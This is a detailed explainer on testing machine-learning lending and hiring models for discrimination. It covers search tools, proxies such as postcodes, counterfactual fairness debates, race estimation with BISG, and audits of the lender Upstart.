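A developer whose search returns 47,644 discriminatory instances has to decide where to start. One solution is to rank them by how much the protected attributes affect the output. DICE, the tool in *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), generates versions of a person with different values of the protected attributes and groups the model's outputs for them into clusters. Its global phase uses gradients to look for people whose versions produce more clusters, and its local phase looks for as many discriminatory instances as possible near those people.

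*Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea. It divides a network's output, which ranges from 0 to 1, into bands 0.05 wide and counts how many bands the versions of one person fall into. For example, if five versions of a loan applicant have estimated repayment chances of 0.62, 0.63, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.88, they fall into three bands.

The HyFair tool first uses a mathematical solver to find a person whose output changes by more than 0.05. It then searches for people with higher counts using simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck. When the search stops improving, HyFair uses the solver to find a new starting point.

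HyFair was tested on 20 neural networks, trained on either the Adult census data or a Portuguese bank's marketing records. On one of the census networks, a four-hour search found an average of 2,245 discriminatory instances. For about four of these, changing the person's protected attributes could produce outputs in 19 of the 20 possible bands, the highest count found. A developer would do well to examine those four first.

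HyFair also looks for conditions that the worst cases share. It generates people similar to them, labels the 5% with the highest counts, and trains a decision tree to separate these from the rest. For the same census network, one explanation included capital gains of at most $11,000, a working week of at most 64 hours, and not being married to a civilian spouse. A developer can then investigate a region of the input space instead of a long list of people.

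These counts are not comparable with those from Aequitas or ADF, because HyFair counts large enough changes in the output rather than changed decisions. HyFair counts a drop from 0.70 to 0.64 as a discriminatory instance even if the person gets the loan either way, but doesn't count a drop from 0.51 to 0.49, even if the cut-off is 0.50 and the person loses the loan.

In *Fairness Testing through Extreme Value Theory* (2025), Monjezi, Trivedi, Kreinovich and Tizpaz-Niari use extreme value theory to study severe cases of discrimination. The theory can estimate the worst effect of a protected attribute from the largest effects seen in a sample, just as engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river records. The estimate depends on how well the sample represents the extremes, so it is weaker than a proof.

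### Counts are not rates

Suppose a guided search of the bank's model finds 5,000 discriminatory instances in 10,000 tests. Race still affects the decision for only 3% of all applicants, not half. The search found so many instances because it started inside the band and took small steps.

Udeshi and colleagues provide real figures for this difference. Besides running Aequitas, they used random sampling to estimate what share of all possible inputs are discriminatory instances:

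| Classifier | Share of Aequitas's tests that found an instance | Estimated share of all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine designed to be fair | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| Random forest | 35.0% | 8.8% |
| Neural network | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| Ordinary support vector machine | 1.2% | 0.3% |

The success rate of a guided search doesn't reliably rank models by how much they discriminate. The classifier designed to be fair has twice the success rate of the random forest, but the random forest discriminates on more than twice as many inputs. The success rate also depends on the tool. For the same census network and protected attribute, it was 9.1% with Aequitas and 18.4% with ADF.

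A tester who wants a rate should therefore go back to random sampling. Udeshi and colleagues tested batches of 1,000 random people and averaged the results, and the average settled after about 400 batches. Their estimate for the classifier designed to be fair has a 95% confidence interval of 3.76% to 3.95%. This is a share of possible inputs, so a bank that wants to estimate how many of its own customers are affected has to sample real applications instead.

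A guided search can still be useful before this estimate. If it finds a cluster of cases among applicants with incomes around $80,000, the bank can take a larger random sample from that income range.

### Whether the counts track group gaps

Du and Chen also measured the gap in favourable predictions between groups. CausalFT usually raised both this gap and the number of discriminatory instances, which they take as further evidence that individual and group measures are correlated. But their results for different models point the other way. These are the figures for gender in the Adult data, using ADF without CausalFT:

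| Model | Discriminatory instances as a share of tests | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| Six-layer neural network | 29.1% | 8.6 points |
| Five-layer neural network | 27.2% | 8.6 points |
| Logistic regression | 17.5% | 19.8 points |
| Random forest | 15.5% | 13.1 points |

The neural networks had the most instances and the smallest gaps, so a higher count need not mean a larger gap, though four models are too few to establish a general pattern. Flips in opposite directions could explain this, because they cancel out in the gap.

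Du and Chen also calculated the gaps from the people that each search generated. If a search tests different people, both measures can rise even though the model is the same. Their results therefore don't show whether a bank with more discriminatory instances would have a larger gap among its real customers. To find out, researchers would have to compare many models, measuring each model's gap on real applications and its rate of flips on a random sample.

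### Proving that no case exists

Proving that a model has no discriminatory cases requires formal verification rather than a longer search. *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (2022) suggests testing for counterexamples within any class of people for which the proof fails.

A proof is easy for the bank's scoring formula. If the bank changes the 0.3 to 0, race cannot affect any decision. For a neural network, a tool such as HyFair writes two copies of the network as equations. Both copies receive the same unprotected attributes but may receive different protected ones, and a solver searches for the largest possible difference between their outputs. If the solver proves that the difference can never exceed 0.05, that limit holds for every possible person.

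Searching these networks is difficult because each neuron can be active or inactive, so every additional neuron doubles the number of combinations the solver may have to consider. The 20 networks in the HyFair experiments had between 10 and 318 neurons, which is tiny by modern standards. HyFair found more counterexamples on 17 of the 20 networks than Fairify, an earlier tool by Biswas and Rajan that uses a different kind of solver. FairQuant, published by Kim, Wang and Wang in 2024, is designed to quantify a network's fairness as well as certify it.

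Akash and colleagues report that they certified two of the bank-marketing networks as fair, and they left both out of the later search. Yet in their own results, Fairify found discriminatory instances in both, an average of 0.6 per run in one and 8.4 in the other. If HyFair and Fairify tested the same condition, the certificates must be wrong. HyFair's solver had a 100-second limit, and Akash and colleagues acknowledge that their certification depends on the time limit and the starting points. Before relying on such a certificate, a bank should check that the solver completed the proof rather than running out of time.

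The bank should also check what the certificate covers. HyFair's condition allows the output to change by up to 0.05, which is enough to change the decision for an applicant close to the cut-off. The certificate does not rule out discrimination through proxies, and neither does a causal score of 0.

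## Choosing realistic applicants: correlated inputs and proxies

A test result depends on which applicants the tester tries. Random tests and guided searches can both generate people who could not exist, and testers learn little about how a bank's customers are treated from a learned model's decisions about such people. Testers also cannot detect discrimination by changing only the race field if the model never receives race but gets much the same information from postcodes or schooling. They can choose more realistic applicants or change several fields together, but each method depends on assumptions they cannot check by running the program.

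### Applicants who could not exist

Themis picks each attribute's value separately, so it can combine values that never occur together. Suppose an input schema lists ages from 18 to 80 and 0 to 40 years in the current job. If Themis picks every value equally often, about 29% of its applicants will have started their job before 16. *Latent Imitator* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the more extreme example of a loan to a 10-year-old. A learned model's answer about such a person is close to arbitrary, because its training data contains nobody similar.

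Unrealistic applicants might seem likely to cause false alarms, but they can also make a model look fairer. Xiao and colleagues trained neural networks on four datasets and measured how often changing only the protected attribute flipped a decision:

| Dataset and protected attribute | Random inputs | Real records |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | 7.1% | 16.3% |
| Adult, age | 10.7% | 26.9% |
| Medical spending, gender | 7.8% | 11.7% |
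| Bank marketing, age | 25.8% | 27.9% |
| German Credit, "gender" column | 14.1% | 15.5% |
| German Credit, age | 42.0% | 42.2% |

For race in the Adult data, the rate for random inputs is less than half the rate for real records. Both tests used the same model and the same kind of change, so the difference comes from the choice of people.

### Generating plausible cases

The tool that Xiao and colleagues built, Latent Imitator, looks for discriminatory instances that resemble real records. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that train against each other. One turns lists of random numbers into artificial people, and the other tries to tell these people from real ones. After training, a small change to a list usually produces a slightly different but still plausible person. The search then has four steps:

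1. The tool generates a million people and records the tested model's decision about each.
2. It keeps the people about whom the model is confident, and finds a flat boundary that roughly separates the lists behind approvals from the lists behind denials.
3. It moves every list straight to this boundary. Because the model's real boundary is probably curved, it also tries a point on either side.
4. It turns the new lists into people, changes only the protected attribute and checks whether the decision changes.

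In one-hour tests of neural networks, Latent Imitator found about 150,000 discriminatory instances on average, three times as many as ExpGA.

Xiao and colleagues measure how natural these instances are by comparing them with the original dataset. Half of the score depends on how closely the distribution of each column matches the original, and half on how closely the relationship between each pair of columns does. Latent Imitator scored between 80% and 83%, while six earlier tools scored between 41% and 74%.

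This is a clear improvement, but the score describes a whole batch, so a few impossible applicants among thousands hardly affect it. It also compares at most two columns at a time. A score of 100% is not the right target either, because people near the approval line differ from the population as a whole.

The score also covers only one person in each pair. Latent Imitator creates the other by changing only the protected attribute. In the Adult data, a married man has the relationship "husband", so changing his sex produces a woman who is still listed as a "husband".

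### False alarms and missed cases

In *FairLay-ML*, Yu, Carreon and colleagues (2024) examined how often this problem changes a test's result. Their tool runs a test like Themis's and lets the user edit the altered person. They picked 100 test cases at random from the Adult data, with sex as the protected attribute, and adjusted related attributes by hand.

In one case, the model predicted a high income for a Black man who worked 80 hours a week as a cleaner, but a low one when only his sex changed. When "husband" also changed to "wife", the prediction was high again, so the low prediction was a false alarm.

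Yu and colleagues report a false positive rate of 20.4% and a false negative rate of 27.5%. With 100 cases, those rates imply these counts:

| | Flip after adjustments | No flip after adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Flip when only sex changes | 37 | 10 |
| No flip when only sex changes | 14 | 39 |

The simple test found 47 flips and the adjusted test found 51, but the two tests gave different results for 24 people. A causal score may therefore be roughly right even when many of the individual examples behind it are wrong, and those examples could mislead a programmer who uses them to debug a model. The sample is small, so each error rate could be more than 10 percentage points too high or too low.

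The adjustments also depend on human judgment. In a class survey, 17 students tried to build a realistic female counterpart to a man with a favourable prediction, so that she would not receive the same prediction. Nine succeeded. Fellow students accepted the counterpart as possible in all twelve of their reviews, but in six they said she was too different from the original man. The students also disagreed about details, such as whether a separated person could still be a husband or wife.

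### Rare people and impossible people

Galhotra and colleagues object that realistic data can hide discrimination against rare kinds of people. The same objection applies to FairML, a tool that changes correlated attributes together. They think this can mask some discrimination, but that the discrimination it does find is more likely to occur in practice.

The objection is persuasive if a bank has few high-income purple applicants, perhaps because it has treated them badly, but much less so for 10-year-olds, who will never apply.

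A tester can exclude impossible applicants and keep rare ones by adding rules such as "nobody started work before 16" and "husbands are male". Themis's schema lists the values of one attribute at a time, so these rules need a separate filter. It also makes sense to report the score for real applicants separately from the score for valid but unusual ones.

### Deleting race and keeping the postcode

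Even with realistic applicants, a flip test for race detects no discrimination if the model has no race input. Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 green and 1,000 purple applicants. Savings have the same distribution in both groups and in both of the city's districts, but 90% of green applicants live in the North and 90% of purple applicants in the South.

The bank's loan officers approved everyone in the top 40% for savings and rejected everyone in the bottom 30%. In the middle 30%, they approved green applicants and rejected purple ones. They therefore approved 70% of green applicants and 40% of purple ones.

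The bank now deletes the race column and trains a model to reproduce these decisions from savings and postcode. Among middle-band applicants in the North, nine out of ten are green and got a loan, so the model does best by approving all of them. In the South, it does best by rejecting all of them.

| Decision-maker | Green approved | Purple approved | Gap | Causal score for race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
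| Loan officers | 70% | 40% | 30 points | 30% |
| Model with savings and postcode | 67% | 43% | 24 points | 0% |

The model preserves 80% of the gap and reproduces 97% of the old decisions, but its causal score for race is 0. Some of the harm now falls on green people in the South, who lose loans because most of their neighbours are purple.

If the bank deletes postcodes too, the model must use the same savings cut-off for everybody, and the gap disappears. But a real bank has many more inputs. Suppose postcode, school and employer each predict race correctly for 80% of people, independently of one another. At least two of the three will be right for about 90% of people, so removing only the strongest proxy may change very little.

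A tester can also run the flip test on postcode instead of race. In this example, changing the postcode flips 30% of decisions. This proves that the model uses postcodes, but not why they matter, and a bank might say that they reflect house prices. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a similar audit for job applications, which neutralises the proxies for protected attributes and measures how the result changes. The audit only requires being able to run the scoring program, but someone still has to decide which inputs are proxies.

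### Testing on the bank's own population

The simplest remedy is to measure the approval gap on an operational profile that includes the link between race and postcode. If Themis instead picks race and postcode independently at random, half of each group lives in each district and the model approves 55% of both groups, so the gap is 0, as is the causal score. With the real pattern of residence, the gap is 24 points.

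This assumes that the bank knows its applicants' races and that future applicants will resemble the profile. The gap also doesn't show what caused it, since a rule based on income alone can produce a gap without any flips.

### Matching real people across groups

A tester can learn more by comparing individuals. *FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) pairs the members of two groups using optimal transport, which makes the total difference between partners as small as possible. When the groups are the same size, everyone has exactly one partner. The test then collects the people whose decision differs from their partner's into a set called the flipset.

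In the postcode example, 900 purple applicants live in the South but only 100 green ones do, so 800 purple applicants need a partner from the North. The best matching pairs them with green applicants who have the same savings. Of these 800, 30% are in the middle band, so 240 rejected purple applicants have an approved partner. FlipTest therefore finds the 24-point gap without a race input. It also ranks the features that differ most between the people in the flipset and their partners, and here postcode would rank first.

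Black and colleagues illustrate this with a hiring model that uses hair length and work experience but not gender. Rejected women whose male partners got the job had much less experience than those partners. Hired women whose partners were rejected tended to have longer hair than the rejected women. An employer could probably defend using experience, but hardly hair length. If the two sets of women are the same size, the overall gap is 0, but the model still treats the rejected women worse than their partners.

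Exact matching is too slow on large datasets, so Black and colleagues train a GAN to approximate it. They treat the flipset as a starting point for investigation and don't claim that the protected attribute caused the differences. The matches depend on how the tester measures distance between people.

FlipTest keeps real differences between the groups. If purple applicants earn less, many of them will be matched with richer green applicants, and a rule based only on income will put people in the flipset. Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, instead hold finances constant by matching each person with the most similar real person in the other group who has the same recorded outcome. They compare features such as income, credit score and debt, but ignore postcodes, because changing someone's race while keeping their postcode can produce a combination that rarely occurs.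 If no match is close enough, they leave the person out.

They use these pairs to look for differences in how a model reaches the same decision. For example, it might approve one applicant mainly because of a high credit score and a financially similar applicant mainly because of a long employment history. To measure this, they calculate how much each input moves an applicant's score away from a reference applicant's score.

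Both partners need the same reference. Suppose one earns $60,000 in a group that averages $50,000, and the other earns $62,000 in a group that averages $55,000. With separate references, income seems to count for less in the second case ($7,000 above average instead of $10,000), even if the model treats income identically. Using $50,000 as the reference for both removes this misleading effect, since the differences are then $10,000 and $12,000.

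On German Credit, Adult and US mortgage data, Popoola and Sheppard found substantial differences in reasoning in models that met ordinary outcome-based criteria, which is evidence that equal decisions can conceal unequal treatment. However, their guarantee assumes that each input's effect stays roughly constant along the path from the reference to the applicant. In a neural network, a small difference in income might change the effect of other inputs without any discrimination. The matches also rely on recorded outcomes, which banks don't have for rejected applicants.

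### Comparing directions

In *fAux*, Castiglione, Wu and colleagues (2022) train a second model to predict the protected attribute from the lender's inputs. They compare the two models' gradients to see whether changes that would make an applicant look more like a member of one group would also change the lender's prediction. This method doesn't require creating pairs.

Suppose a lender's model has a gradient of 0.8 for savings and 0.6 for the average income in the applicant's postcode. If only the postcode figure helps to predict race, the model that predicts race could have gradients of 0 and 1. Multiplying the matching gradients and adding the results gives 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, which suggests that the lender's model is using information about race. A lender's model that used only savings would give 0.

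Castiglione and colleagues tested this on eight artificial datasets with known bias. A version that puts all gradients on the same scale had an average precision of 0.82 to 1.00 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.43 to 0.88 for FlipTest. The method became unreliable when the data contained little bias or the second model predicted the protected attribute poorly. It also needs access to the gradients of the lender's model.

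The test cannot show whether using an input is legitimate. If green applicants have more savings, savings help predict race, and a lender that considers savings will get a higher discrimination score. Castiglione and colleagues treat a credit model's use of income as discrimination for this reason, but a bank would consider it ordinary lending.

### Changing what race causes

Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, holds when the decision would be the same if the applicant had belonged to another group and everything that depends on group membership had changed accordingly. A tester who changes an applicant's race must also change the postcode if race affects where people live. Working out these changes requires a causal model, which is a set of equations for how each attribute depends on the others.

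In the postcode example, suppose everyone has a fixed amount of luck in finding housing, between 0 and 1. Green people live in the North if their luck is above 0.1, but purple people need more than 0.9. Purple people in the South therefore have luck between 0 and 0.9, and eight ninths of them would live in the North if they were green. When the tester changes race and lets postcode follow, 24% of all purple applicants gain a loan.

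Another researcher might argue that race doesn't affect where today's applicants live, and that both race and postcode reflect where their grandparents settled. In that model, changing an applicant's race doesn't change their postcode, and no decision changes. Both models can fit the same records, so we can't tell from the data which is right. The choice of model also matters for savings. If race affects wages and wages affect savings, a lender that applies the same savings cut-off to everyone can still fail the test.

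In *Testing for Causal Fairness*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) compare the distribution of a model's outputs before and after a change to the protected attribute. The user sets a tolerance so that the test can ignore a trivial difference, such as average ratings of 73% for men and 73.5% for women, which an ordinary statistical test might report as unfair.

The method leaves the non-sensitive inputs unchanged, so it would miss the postcode model. It also assumes that either value of the protected attribute is possible with any combination of other characteristics, which is false when the attribute is sex and the applicant is a husband. Like the gap in approval rates, a comparison of whole distributions can miss decisions that flip in opposite directions. Galhotra and colleagues raised this objection to counterfactual fairness in 2017.

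### A regulator certifies a bank

Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, work through what a regulator would have to do to certify a bank's loan program. The bank reveals every input and how it obtains it, and lets the regulator run the program, but can keep the rest secret. The regulator sorts the variables into three kinds:

- Sensitive variables include race, gender and religion, together with anything that causes them, such as the religion of the applicant's parents.
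- Allowed variables, such as salary, may affect the decision although they correlate with sensitive ones. The bank has to show a business need for each.
- Disallowed variables are all the others, and they must not act as proxies.

The program is fair if its decision never changes when the sensitive variables change and the allowed variables stay the same. This has to hold for each applicant, not just on average.

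To find proxies, the regulator checks whether a disallowed variable Y gives information about a sensitive variable X:

|Pr(X = x) − Pr(X = x | Y = y)| / sd(X) < ε

Here sd(X) is the standard deviation of X, and ε is a limit that the regulator chooses. In the postcode example, 50% of all applicants are green, compared with 90% of those in the North. The standard deviation is 0.5, so the result is (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.8. With a limit of 0.1, the bank could not use postcodes unless the regulator allowed them.

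The regulator also has to check combinations of variables. Chockler and Halpern imagine that equal numbers of men and women own pets, but that pet ownership correlates with salary only among men. Pet ownership then provides information about gender only when combined with salary.

The bank could also hide gender inside an allowed variable. For example, it could convert salaries into its own currency units and change the last digit to 0 for men and 1 for women. A salary of 87,325 would become 87,320 or 87,321, and the program could base its whole decision on gender. The regulator therefore needs to know how the bank calculates each input.

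Allowing a variable can make an unfair program fair. Suppose the program approves anyone who has a high salary or wants a small loan, and in the causal model women have low salaries and men have high ones. A woman who wants a large loan is rejected, but would be approved if she were a man, because her salary would then be high. If salary is allowed, the regulator holds her salary constant when changing her gender, and the decision no longer changes.

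Allowing a variable can also make a fair program unfair. Suppose the program approves anyone with a high salary or low impulsivity, and in the causal model men are high on both and women are low on both, so everybody gets a loan. But if salary is an allowed variable, the regulator holds a woman's salary at "low" while changing her gender. Her impulsivity then becomes high, and the program rejects her. The verdict therefore depends on which variables are allowed. Chockler and Halpern expect that groups who disagree with a verdict may challenge the list of allowed variables in court.

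Chockler and Halpern prove that deciding whether a program is fair to every possible applicant is co-NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. But there are few sensitive variables, so the regulator can quickly try all their values for one real person and repeat this for a large sample of applicants.

This is sensible for a regulator who cares about the bank's actual customers, although the sample may include few people from groups that rarely apply. Regular checks on new applications would reduce this problem. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that a bank with better machine learning than the regulator might find proxies that the regulator misses.

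### "The same person with another race"

Some philosophers and legal scholars object to the idea behind many of these tests. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that if racial categories are a product of history and not biology, we cannot coherently imagine an otherwise identical person of another race. Slavery, segregation and immigration law gave these categories their meaning, and race shapes how people interpret a person's other traits.

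*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman et al., 2025) gives the example of a researcher who changes a job applicant's race from Black to white but keeps the name Jamal and a degree from Howard University, a historically Black university. This changes the social meaning of the name and degree, even though the words on the CV stay the same.

In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) direct the objection at causal diagrams, which assume modularity, meaning that a researcher can change one causal link without affecting the others. Going to Sunday Mass, for example, is part of what being Catholic means, not simply an effect of it. If all Catholics went to a synagogue on Saturdays instead, the word "Catholic" would no longer refer to the same thing. They argue that the association of mathematics with men is likewise part of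 what sex means in society, so a diagram should not treat choice of university department as a separate effect of sex.

This is a serious problem for counterfactual fairness, which needs a causal model that separates race from its effects. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) likewise concludes that the approach might require an incoherent theory of what race is. Researchers have tried to adapt:

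- *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) compares people who resemble the complainant with people who resemble the complainant's counterfactual version, whose other attributes may have changed along with race.
- Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, keep race fixed and ask what different starting conditions would explain a different outcome for the same person.

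A flip test on software is simpler to defend because it measures the program, not society. Race is a value in a field, so a tester can change it without imagining a different life for the applicant. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* similarly argues for auditing only the scoring program's own use of proxies, which requires no causal model of the world.

This defence works for the narrow claim that, whatever race is, the program depends on the race field if changing that field changes the output. But a score of 0 doesn't show that the applicant would have got the same decision if they had grown up as a member of another race.

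Some researchers apply a similar idea to human decisions by defining the effect of race as the effect of perceived race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) note that this is the predominant view in causal inference research. They also note that researchers commonly equate this effect with disparate treatment, the legal term for treating people differently because of a protected attribute.

Mossé and colleagues try to defend the causal view of discrimination without separating race from the things that make it up. They compare race to a colour. If a bird pecks at anything red, it pecks at a crimson object both because the object is crimson and because it is red. Changing an object from red to blue always changes its exact shade, but redness can still be a cause. In their account, race is a higher-level description of many smaller facts about a person, and changing race means changing some of those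 facts. The researcher has to state which ones, so that others can challenge the choice.

The tester therefore has to decide which fields to change together. In the postcode example, 30% of decisions flip if the tester considers neighbourhood part of race and changes both fields, but none flip if the tester considers it a separate fact about the applicant and changes race alone.

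## Testing real lenders, where race is often not recorded

The tests described so far require the tester to run a lender's program at will and to know the race stated in each application. Someone testing a working lender may be unable to do either. Outsiders can usually only fill in an application form and read the offer. A regulator or an invited monitor can study real applications, but US law generally bars lenders from asking about race or sex, so the records often omit them. Home loans are the main exception, because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) requires many lenders to collect this information.

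### Estimating race from a name and an address

For other loans, auditors have to estimate race. A common US method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames and neighbourhoods. The version in the CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) starts with the share of people with the applicant's surname who belong to each racial or ethnic group. It multiplies each share by the proportion of that group's US population living in the applicant's area, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. For surname s, area g and group r,

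P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) · P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) · P(g | r′)

where the sum covers every group. Here is the calculation for someone called Smith who lives in California:

| Group | Share of Smiths | Share of group living in California | Product | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 73.35% | 7.91% | 5.80% | 72.0% |
| Black | 22.22% | 6.03% | 1.34% | 16.6% |
| Hispanic | 1.56% | 27.76% | 0.43% | 5.4% |
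| Multiracial | 1.63% | 17.52% | 0.29% | 3.5% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.40% | 33.35% | 0.13% | 1.7% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.85% | 7.86% | 0.07% | 0.8% |

About 12% of all Americans live in California but only 6% of Black Americans do, so the address lowers the probability that this Smith is Black from 22% to 17%. The CFPB used a whole state to keep the example simple. In practice it prefers a census block group, which is far smaller and often much more informative.

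The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname and address are unrelated. Its estimates would be wrong if, for example, Black people named Jones favoured a neighbourhood that other Black people and Joneses of other races did not. *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023), by Greengard and Gelman, reduces this problem by using state voter files to learn where each surname occurs.

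The CFPB tested its version on 190,435 mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that stated the applicant's race. A randomly chosen Black applicant had a higher estimated probability of being Black than a randomly chosen non-Black applicant 95% of the time. But only 39% of the Black applicants had an estimated probability of 80% or more, so an auditor who used 80% as a cut-off would miss most of them. With the same cut-off, the auditor would count 8,314 Hispanic applicants when there were actually 11,073. The CFPB also had to leave out 12% of its original sample, nearly always because the surname was not on the census list.

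### How the estimate distorts the gap

Suppose a lender doesn't know which of its applicants are green and which are purple. Their surnames and addresses divide them into two groups of equal size. In the first group, 80% of people are green, and in the second, 20% are. The lender approves 66% of the first group and 54% of the second. An auditor could estimate the gap between green and purple applicants in three ways:

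| Method | Green approval rate | Purple approval rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off: treat everyone in the first group as green and everyone in the second as purple | 66% | 54% | 12 points |
| Weighting: count each person as partly green and partly purple | 63.6% | 56.4% | 7.2 points |
| Regression: find the two rates that would produce 66% and 54% in these mixtures | 70% | 50% | 20 points |

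The correct answer depends on how the lender makes decisions, and the auditor's records are identical in the following two cases. If the lender approves 70% of green applicants and 50% of purple ones wherever they live, the regression is right and weighting misses almost two thirds of the gap. If the lender looks only at the address and treats both colours alike within each group, weighting is right and the regression gives nearly three times the true gap.

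Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, consider the assumption behind weighting unsound for most lending, because race is related to approval in many ways that surname and address do not capture, particularly through economic differences. McCartan, Fisher and Goldin (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, find that errors in BISG generally make racial gaps look smaller than they are.

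The regression can do worse than the simpler methods when lenders use information linked to an applicant's neighbourhood, as many do. This happened in one simulation by Fisher and colleagues, where living in a particular area changed the chance of approval by about 30 percentage points. They suggest estimating race from the surname alone if address affects decisions directly, which avoids the problem but makes the results less precise.

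Mortgage records include race, so researchers can use them to check these methods. Fisher and colleagues used 54,248 applications for home-purchase loans in the Los Angeles area in 2023. Black applicants were approved at 86.9% of the rate for white applicants, Asian or Pacific Islander applicants at 99.1%, and Hispanic applicants at 100.3%. The public records contain no names, so the researchers gave each applicant a random surname typical of their race. They then hid the applicants' race and tried to recover the 86.9% figure.

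Weighting was typically off by 10.6 percentage points, and its errors made the lenders look fairer, with a ratio of around 97%. The best regression was off by 2.2 points. It also used a better starting estimate of the applicants' racial mix, adjusted for their incomes. The adjustment matters because Hispanic people made up 45% of the area's population but only 17% of its mortgage applicants. The test somewhat favors the regression, because a random surname can affect approval only through race. All three researchers are affiliated with the company Stratyfy.

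The 86.9% is a raw ratio, which doesn't take account of income, debt or credit history.

### Measures for approvals and prices

That ratio is an adverse impact ratio (AIR), which is the protected group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. For outcomes on a scale, such as interest rates, lenders often use the standardized mean difference (SMD). This is the protected group's average minus the comparison group's, divided by the standard deviation of the outcome across all applicants.

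Suppose a program calculates these interest rates for ten applicants:

- Green applicants: 10%, 14%, 18%, 22% and 26%, with an average of 18%.
- Purple applicants: 14%, 18%, 22%, 26% and 30%, with an average of 22%.

The standard deviation of all ten rates is 6 points, so the SMD is (22 − 18) / 6 = 0.67. If the bank rejects anyone whose rate would be above 25%, it approves four of the five green applicants and three of the five purple ones. The AIR is 60% / 80% = 0.75.

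If the bank raises its limit to 30%, it approves everyone and the AIR becomes 1, but it still charges purple applicants higher interest rates. A disparity can therefore move from approvals to prices without any change in the program's risk estimates, so an auditor should measure disparities in both approvals and prices.

The AIR is also rather insensitive when a lender approves nearly everyone. Approval rates of 99% and 91% give a ratio of 0.92, yet the second group is nine times as likely to be turned down.

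### Upstart from the outside

*Educational Redlining*, published by the nonprofit Student Borrower Protection Center in February 2020, reported a test of Upstart, an online lending platform that uses machine learning and considers applicants' education. The Center requested quotes to refinance $30,000 of student loans for a fictional 24-year-old analyst in New York City with a bachelor's degree, an income of $50,000 and $5,000 in savings. According to KPBS (2020), the group submitted dozens of applications and changed only the school.

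The report gives details for three schools: New York University, the historically Black Howard University, and New Mexico State University, which the US government classes as a Hispanic-serving institution. These were the offers for a five-year loan:

| School | Annual percentage rate (APR) | Upfront fee | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York University | 16.34% | $1,231 | $42,288 |
| New Mexico State University | 19.23% | $1,862 | $44,011 |
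| Howard University | 21.29% | $1,960 | $45,785 |

The Howard graduate would pay about $3,500 more than the New York University graduate. Over three years the difference was $583, so the gap depends heavily on the length of the loan.

This flip test on a possible proxy for race is good evidence that naming a different school could change Upstart's price. It can't show how much more Black borrowers paid on average, which would depend on which schools real applicants attended and on the rest of their applications. It also doesn't show whether the school helped to predict repayment.

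The Center made a weaker comparison at the bank Wells Fargo, between two different loan products repaid over 12 and 15 years. Using the middle of each advertised range of interest rates, it found that a community college student would pay $1,134 more on a $10,000 loan than a student at a four-year college. At the top of each range, the community college student would pay $135 less in total.

Upstart disputed the Center's findings, but it changed how it used education after senators wrote to the company and after the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, raised concerns. It began grouping schools by graduates' incomes instead of students' average admission test scores. It also adjusted the figures for schools where at least 80% of students belong to the same minority group. If graduates of such a school earn 10% more than the average for these schools, the program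 treats the school as 10% above the average for all schools.

The 80% rule leaves out many schools that the government classes as minority-serving, such as New Mexico State, where about 59% of students were Hispanic. Nobody has published a repeat of the 2020 test that would show whether the Howard penalty shrank, and the monitor the parties later appointed did not measure the effect of the changes.

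### Upstart from the inside

In December 2020, the three parties agreed to let Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, access Upstart's data and test the model. Upstart's program first predicts each applicant's risk of default and early repayment, then uses these predictions to set an interest rate, and rejects anyone whose rate is above every eligible lender's limit.

For its second report, published in November 2021, the firm analysed people who had applied in the first three months of that year. It assumed the same loan amount and repayment period for everyone, and applied the limits of one large partner bank. It left out anyone who failed the partner banks' own entry requirements, so that the results would reflect Upstart's model. The firm investigated further if an AIR was below 0.90 or an SMD was above 0.30, thresholds that it said many lenders use internally.

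Only Black applicants had an AIR below 0.90. Women were also approved less often than men, but their AIR was above the threshold. Hispanic applicants, Asian or Pacific Islander applicants and people aged 62 or over were approved at least as often as their comparison groups. Black, Hispanic and female applicants faced somewhat higher interest rates, but every SMD was below 0.30. The public report doesn't give the ratios, so readers cannot tell how far below 0.90 the AIR for Black applicants was.

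The firm estimated race with BISG and the weighting method, which usually makes gaps look smaller. It estimated sex from first names with an 80% cut-off, which can have the same effect. The finding for Black applicants is fairly secure, since the true ratio was probably even lower. The results for Hispanic applicants and women are less reassuring, because a real gap could have looked too small to reach the threshold.

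Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) found the approval gap for Black applicants again in data from the third quarter of 2021 and the first quarter of 2022. In the 2021 data, the difference in the model's risk scores alone also exceeded the SMD threshold.

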